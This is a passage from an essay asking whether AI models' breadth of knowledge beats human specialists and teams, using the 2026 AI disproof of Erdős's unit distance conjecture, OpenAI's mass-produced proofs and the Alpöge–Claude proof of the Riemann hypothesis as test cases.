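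Patel attributes this progress to great persistence and "a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from lots of adjacent domains". That is close to the breadth argument, but it covers only adjacent domains. Many people are experts in both algebra and geometry, whereas very few were experts in both fish oil and Raynaud's. These systems also had extensive post-training, so their success is only weak evidence that prediction alone teaches a model to make such connections.

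The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, without that ability. Both can be right, because people had already chosen those problems and stated them precisely. The models only had to find which ideas to combine, while Swanson also had to work out what to aim for.

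### What would beat a team

A model could make a connection that no individual would have made and still fail the team standard, which requires beating specialists who can confer and have ample time. The fish-oil hypothesis wouldn't meet that standard, because a Raynaud's specialist and a fish-oil researcher could probably have reached the same idea in one conversation if someone had introduced them.

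With enough time, a team doesn't need to know in advance which specialists to introduce to each other. If 1,000 specialists, one from each field, talked in pairs for half an hour and then changed partners, everyone would have met everyone else after 999 rounds, or about 500 hours. At 40 hours a week, the team would get through all 499,500 pairs of fields in about three months. No one will organise this, so a model that makes such connections quickly would still be very useful, but it would save the specialists time rather than find something they couldn't.

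To meet the team standard, a model would have to make a connection that specialists in both fields had looked for together and missed. In half an hour, specialists can compare the main ideas of their fields, but they can't try a difficult technique from one on a problem in the other. A model might do better at this if it can work with the details of both fields at once, or try far more combinations than people could discuss.

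A fair test would give the team the same question and the same access to the literature as the model. It would also count the model's failures, because if the model proposes a thousand treatments and only one is right, other people still have to do most of the work to find it. Someone would also have to check that the answer hadn't already been published. Patel recalls that when AI began solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, people suspected that nobody had seriously tried those problems, or that the literature already contained a similar solution.

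Nobody is likely to run such a test on a large scale, but famous open problems come fairly close to it. If people who knew both relevant fields worked on a problem for decades without solving it, that is some evidence of what a team can't do. The evidence is weaker if they worked separately, or if most of them spent their time trying to prove the wrong answer.

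## The unit distance disproof and the mathematics of 2026 as a test

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a geometrical conjecture by Paul Erdős. Specialists in the field had thought about the problem for decades, but the disproof came from a branch of number theory that few of them use. This makes it a good case for asking what breadth contributes to a discovery. It is also unusually well documented, because nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and each commented on it, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues).

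### Erdős's problem and the square grid

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*, because each point away from the edge belongs to four such pairs and each pair contains two points.

Shrinking the grid gives more pairs at distance 1. On a grid with a spacing of 1, each point has 12 others at a distance of 5. Four lie straight along the grid lines, and eight lie 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, all 12 are at distance 1, and the number of pairs approaches 6*n*. Using √1,105 instead of 5 gives even more pairs, because 1,105 is the sum of two squares in four different ways (4² + 33² is one). Each point then has 32 others at distance √1,105, so shrinking the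 grid by that factor gives almost 16*n* pairs.

In larger grids, a point can have even more neighbours at a single distance. With the best distance for each size of grid, the number of pairs is about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, but extremely slowly, because log log *n* is only about 2.6 for a million points and 5.4 for 10¹⁰⁰. Erdős conjectured that the exponent falls towards 1 for every arrangement, so that none does much better than the grid. The best proven upper limit on the exponent is 4/3, which dates from 1984.

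The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

### Number systems of growing degree

The grid works because of how prime numbers factor. We can treat the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. When *a* and *b* are whole numbers, *a* + *bi* is a Gaussian integer, and some primes split into smaller factors among the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which lies one unit from zero, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. On the grid we shrank to a fifth, the move ends at another grid point, so the two points form a pair.

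Other primes, such as 13 and 17, split too, and combining them produces more steps of length 1. But every new prime makes the denominator larger, so the grid needs finer spacing and many more points. These extra points offset most of the gain, so the exponent falls back towards 1.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Many number systems, called number fields, extend the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. The degree is two for numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, but it can be a thousand or a million in other fields. In a suitable field, a single prime splits into as many factors as the degree. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues uses the prime 101. As the degree rises, there are more ways to combine the factors, so the number of steps of length 1 can grow exponentially while the denominator stays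 the same.

Fields of higher degree usually present two obstacles. Their whole numbers tend to lie further apart, and fewer combinations of factors correspond to actual numbers. Number theorists measure the first with the discriminant and the second with the class number. Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 that there are infinite towers of fields in which the discriminant grows slowly enough, which also limits the class number.

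The proof then turns a field into points in a plane. The whole numbers of a field of degree 2,000 form a lattice, the equivalent of a grid, in a space of 2,000 dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and keeps only two coordinates of each, which flattens them onto a plane. The fields are of a special type where a step of length 1 in the plane also has length 1 in every other pair of coordinates, so such a step can't move a point far outside the region.

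Both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point now grow exponentially with the degree. Suppose each increase in degree multiplies the points by 1,000 and the neighbours by 2. Each point then has about *n*⁰·¹ neighbours however large *n* becomes, so the exponent stays at 1.1. The actual exponent in the simplified proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to disprove the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, later raised the exponent to 1.014.

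The main tools were already in the literature. Hendrik Lenstra had used such towers to build error-correcting codes, and others had used them to pack spheres. But those problems involve many dimensions from the start, so a high-dimensional lattice is a more obvious thing to try there than in Erdős's problem, which is about the plane.

### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks more than a thousand of Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people rediscovered old solutions. AI later solved several of the easier ones, and some observers concluded that Erdős's problems were trivial. Bloom responded in April 2026 by listing ten important problems, including the unit distance problem. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not within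 a month.

Bloom names four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction. They had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed, and expect that other number fields were worth exploring at length. They also had to know enough class field theory, the part of number theory that the towers come from, to see that existing results would complete the construction. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

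Only the last condition is purely about breadth. The first is about time, and the second and third are about being willing to pursue something that will probably fail.

Sawin explains why an expert who did try number fields might have given up. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one field and take more and more of its points, but every field gives exactly the rate that Erdős had already achieved. An expert would see no sign in the calculation that a field of higher degree would help, and so no reason to try a sequence of them.

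Jacob Tsimerman is the most informative case, because he had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He tried families of number fields whose degree stayed below a fixed limit. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. One has to decide how large the primes and the region should be and how much splitting to demand, with little intuition to guide these choices. Tsimerman therefore had the right knowledge and was looking for the right kind of answer in nearly the right place. He mainly lacked the time and inclination to continue. He suggests that AI may have an advantage here, because it can explore difficult territory for longer than mathematicians can without getting overwhelmed.

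### How many hints an expert would need

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to him to require a major new idea.

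Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert could replace *k* bits of hints by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers suggests a measure like 2ᵏ + *t*, where *t* is the time the expert needs with the hints.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample rather than a proof. Gowers points out that a hint that chooses between two options is worth more than one bit if it is surprising. If geometers gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would be worth −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, by the same formula as the loss on a token. The second hint would be to generalise the best known construction. The third, which Sawin suggested, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors bounded in size. An expert might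 need more hints after that, but Gowers suspects the whole series would be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 proof about a closely related problem, how few different distances *n* points can have, would need a much longer series.

Gowers's measure helps to separate breadth from patience. If a system can make 1,000 times as many attempts as a person, that replaces only about 10 bits of hints, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Patience therefore helps a lot with proofs that need short hints but hardly at all with proofs that need long ones. Breadth makes some hints unnecessary. A geometer who has never heard of infinite towers of fields would need a long explanation, but a number theorist would need only a reminder. A model that has read the literature of both subjects should be closer to the number theorist.

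Gowers attributes the model's success both to AI's encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics, which helps it find surprising connections, and to its being less deterred than people by the risk of wasting time. In May he thought AI might simply have an advantage on certain types of problem, but he also expected it to solve many problems soon that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

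### The team that nobody assembled

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the experts who wrote the remarks had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's solution. But nobody had any particular reason to bring them together, and they might not have agreed to work on the problem.

If Wood is right, the disproof doesn't meet the team standard because, like Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, it was within reach of a well-chosen team. But her imagined team has a considerable advantage, since asking it for a counterexample gives it Gowers's first hint, and choosing number theorists for it gives it much of the second. A team of geometers with ample time might have spent decades trying to prove the conjecture, as geometers actually did. Tsimerman also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

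Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, is more critical of how mathematicians organise their work. He says a short solution can go unnoticed for so long because people settle on a false belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from an area that most people working on the problem don't know. He thinks both explanations should make mathematicians uncomfortable, because they suggest that the incentives to specialise "have cost us some high-quality science". The narrowing that Jones found among inventors does the same harm, since it leaves fewer people who would notice that a theorem from one field answers a question in another.

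Litt also says that a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas AI has done its best independent work by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI found the disproof this way, while testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. A model that covers many fields can work through a list without anyone first deciding which specialist should look at each problem.

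### Breadth, patience and invention

Breadth was necessary for the disproof, since someone who knew only geometry couldn't have found it. But it wasn't sufficient, because Tsimerman and Sawin know the number theory very well and hadn't found it. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a huge range of techniques. The model's chain of thought supports this. According to Arul Shankar, it spent most of its effort trying to refute the conjecture, which most experts wouldn't have done, and went fairly quickly through a wide range of ideas from different parts of mathematics.

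Shankar thinks the model also had ideas of its own. When the crucial one appeared, the model stopped jumping between approaches and worked methodically towards the proof. Shankar breaks this idea into two changes. First, the model fixed the primes and let the number field vary, whereas Erdős had done the reverse. Some number theorists make that switch routinely. Second, the model used a tower of fields of increasing degree, which is much less common in problems with a fixed number of dimensions. Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out, though he calls this a very human proof.

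Recombination and invention are hard to separate here. Each component had a precedent, but nobody had put them together for this purpose, and much human mathematics is original in the same sense. The model also didn't copy a finished argument from another paper. It used a more complicated tower than it needed, controlling how many primes split when one would have been enough, as Sawin noticed after reading the proof. Wood objects that it failed to cite closely related earlier work. A person who did that could plausibly claim not to have known the work, but a model is "familiar" with all of it in some sense.

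These explanations apply to a model that does more than predict text. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, without special training for mathematics or for this problem. It could have learned most of what it knows about number fields through prediction, but post-training probably contributed a lot to its ability to try an approach, find that it fails and try another. In early 2026, a base model's best prediction for the rest of a text on this problem would have been another attempt to prove Erdős's conjecture. The disproof therefore shows what a model can do with broad knowledge, not what prediction alone produces.

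### From one problem to hundreds

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the unit distance result as an existence proof, which shows that AI can contribute something highly significant to mathematics but not how often it does. Several more famous conjectures were settled in the summer of 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge mentions two that were refuted in the last ten days of July, one 30 years old and the other 153 years old.

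On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an internal version of its Astra model. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that there had been no progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. That is about $200 per problem.

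OpenAI didn't publish the number of failures. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried, and reported that it had failed on the Millennium Prize problems. At that rate, ten solutions would have taken between 200 and 1,000 attempts. If a failure cost as much as a success, the project would have cost between $40,000 and $200,000, which is still cheap for ten results of this kind. A company can afford to let a model fail on 95 problems out of 100 at that price, so patience is a more plausible explanation for these results than it would be for a single solution that took a person years.

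OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, is better documented. It contained papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, for a success rate of 9%. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which isn't unusual for new mathematics. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro.

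These papers cover most areas of mathematics and include problems that specialists consider major in their own fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu says the group theory section included almost all the major open problems in his field. No mathematician could have written even a rough draft of the whole collection, so the model easily passes the single-person standard within mathematics. In many areas, it also solved problems that the best specialists had been unable to solve. Under Zhang and colleagues' theorems, a predictor that only selects the right author for each question could not do this.

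Roman Sauer's reaction describes the model's breadth. His favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over a long time. He had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper about curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another paper. The model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. Sauer knew the trick better than anyone, but he hadn't thought of applying it to these problems.

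Gowers's relief in May depended on the idea that counterexamples suit AI better than proofs. But Leech and colleagues found that, by October, counterexamples made up only 78 of the 372 AI results, or 21%. Such a low share is hard to explain if AI succeeds mainly by trying many constructions until one works.

The figure doesn't show how many of the proofs depended on combining distant fields, though, and a model with expertise in only one field could also produce proofs if it worked long enough. It also doesn't show whether the proofs contain new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that the October papers do contain clever new ideas, and he expects that mathematicians who understood those ideas would find many more uses for them.

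In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) called frontier AI superhuman at solving open problems, which is close to the best-specialist standard. Dozens of problems had been solved within a few months, some by AI alone and others by people who relied heavily on it. A few years earlier, people had mocked such models for failing to multiply numbers reliably.

### What the Riemann proof combines

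The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test than any of these, because nobody chose it after seeing which problems AI could solve. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that for decades people had named proving it as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Before it was proved, one could still ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

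One of the October papers had already come surprisingly close. It proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, when nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The model needed far more than the typical three hours of work to produce it.

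On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes several independent checks, all of which confirmed the proof.

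By Alpöge's account, he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the real problem that most resembled it. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he says. The argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov used on an analogue of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's method counts some zeros several times, and it was unclear how to do the equivalent for the ordinary whole numbers. The proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the chain's length, about √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or a thousand when *X* is a million.

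Theta lifts were a standard tool, but it was unusual to chain this many together. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations. The estimate draws on theta lifts, Galois representations (which describe the symmetries of equations) and bounds from another part of number theory. The transformations then turn the estimate into a statement about where the zeros lie. So much of the proof is familiar mathematics, and most of what is new seems to be how the hard estimate combines known tools.

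The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure the proof's range in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The five were the Riemann proof, an AI proof about the flow of fluids, and three human proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields, both the highest figures of the five. This is some evidence that the proof is unusually broad, but Zador isn't a mathematician, and a program assigned the fields, mostly from file names. A very long proof also has more steps that could fall in different fields.

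According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, but they are still working to understand it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof is rapidly getting shorter. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had rewritten it with Claude in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. In December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that leaves out the proof of one crucial arithmetic bound. Rubinstein has listed the published results that the original proof uses, and his 265-page guide reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Until people understand those parts, they can't be sure whether the proof contains a deep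 new idea or is a very long combination of old ones.

The Riemann proof is stronger evidence against human teams than the unit distance disproof. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, and unlike the geometers, most were trying to prove the right answer. They also knew many of the relevant fields and could read each other's work. But a person and a model produced the proof together, and Alpöge had spent years preparing for the problem. The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude alone would have beaten a team, especially one that had the October results and time to digest them.

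### Broad machines and deep people

In interviews and in a March 2026 paper with Tanya Klowden, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested a division of labour in which AI contributes breadth and people contribute depth. A model can try standard methods from every field on thousands of problems, while a person can stay with one problem and come to understand it. The unit distance disproof fits this division reasonably well. The model found a connection that specialists had overlooked, and mathematicians then simplified the argument and worked out why nobody had found the connection before.

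According to Zador, Tao said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October, Tao said on a podcast that the hypothesis was still out of AI's reach and that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later. Few others expected it so soon either. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement.

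Tao's forecast was wrong about the date, but his March remark may have been right about the method, since the proof seems to depend on a new connection. If so, the mistake was to assume that finding one would take a depth that AI lacked. Briefly trying a standard method on one problem after another would not produce a chain of √*X* theta lifts. If depth means carrying a long and difficult argument through to the end, the division no longer held after November.

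Depth can also mean understanding why a result is true and knowing which questions are worth asking. People still contributed most of that in 2026. Erdős, Riemann and others had chosen the problems, and Alpöge recognised which simplified case to follow. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. McBurnett reports that Tao now wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

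But AI also helps people digest proofs. Rubinstein wrote his guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, and Sernau's team used Claude to shorten it. Gowers had already guessed in May that AI would soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.
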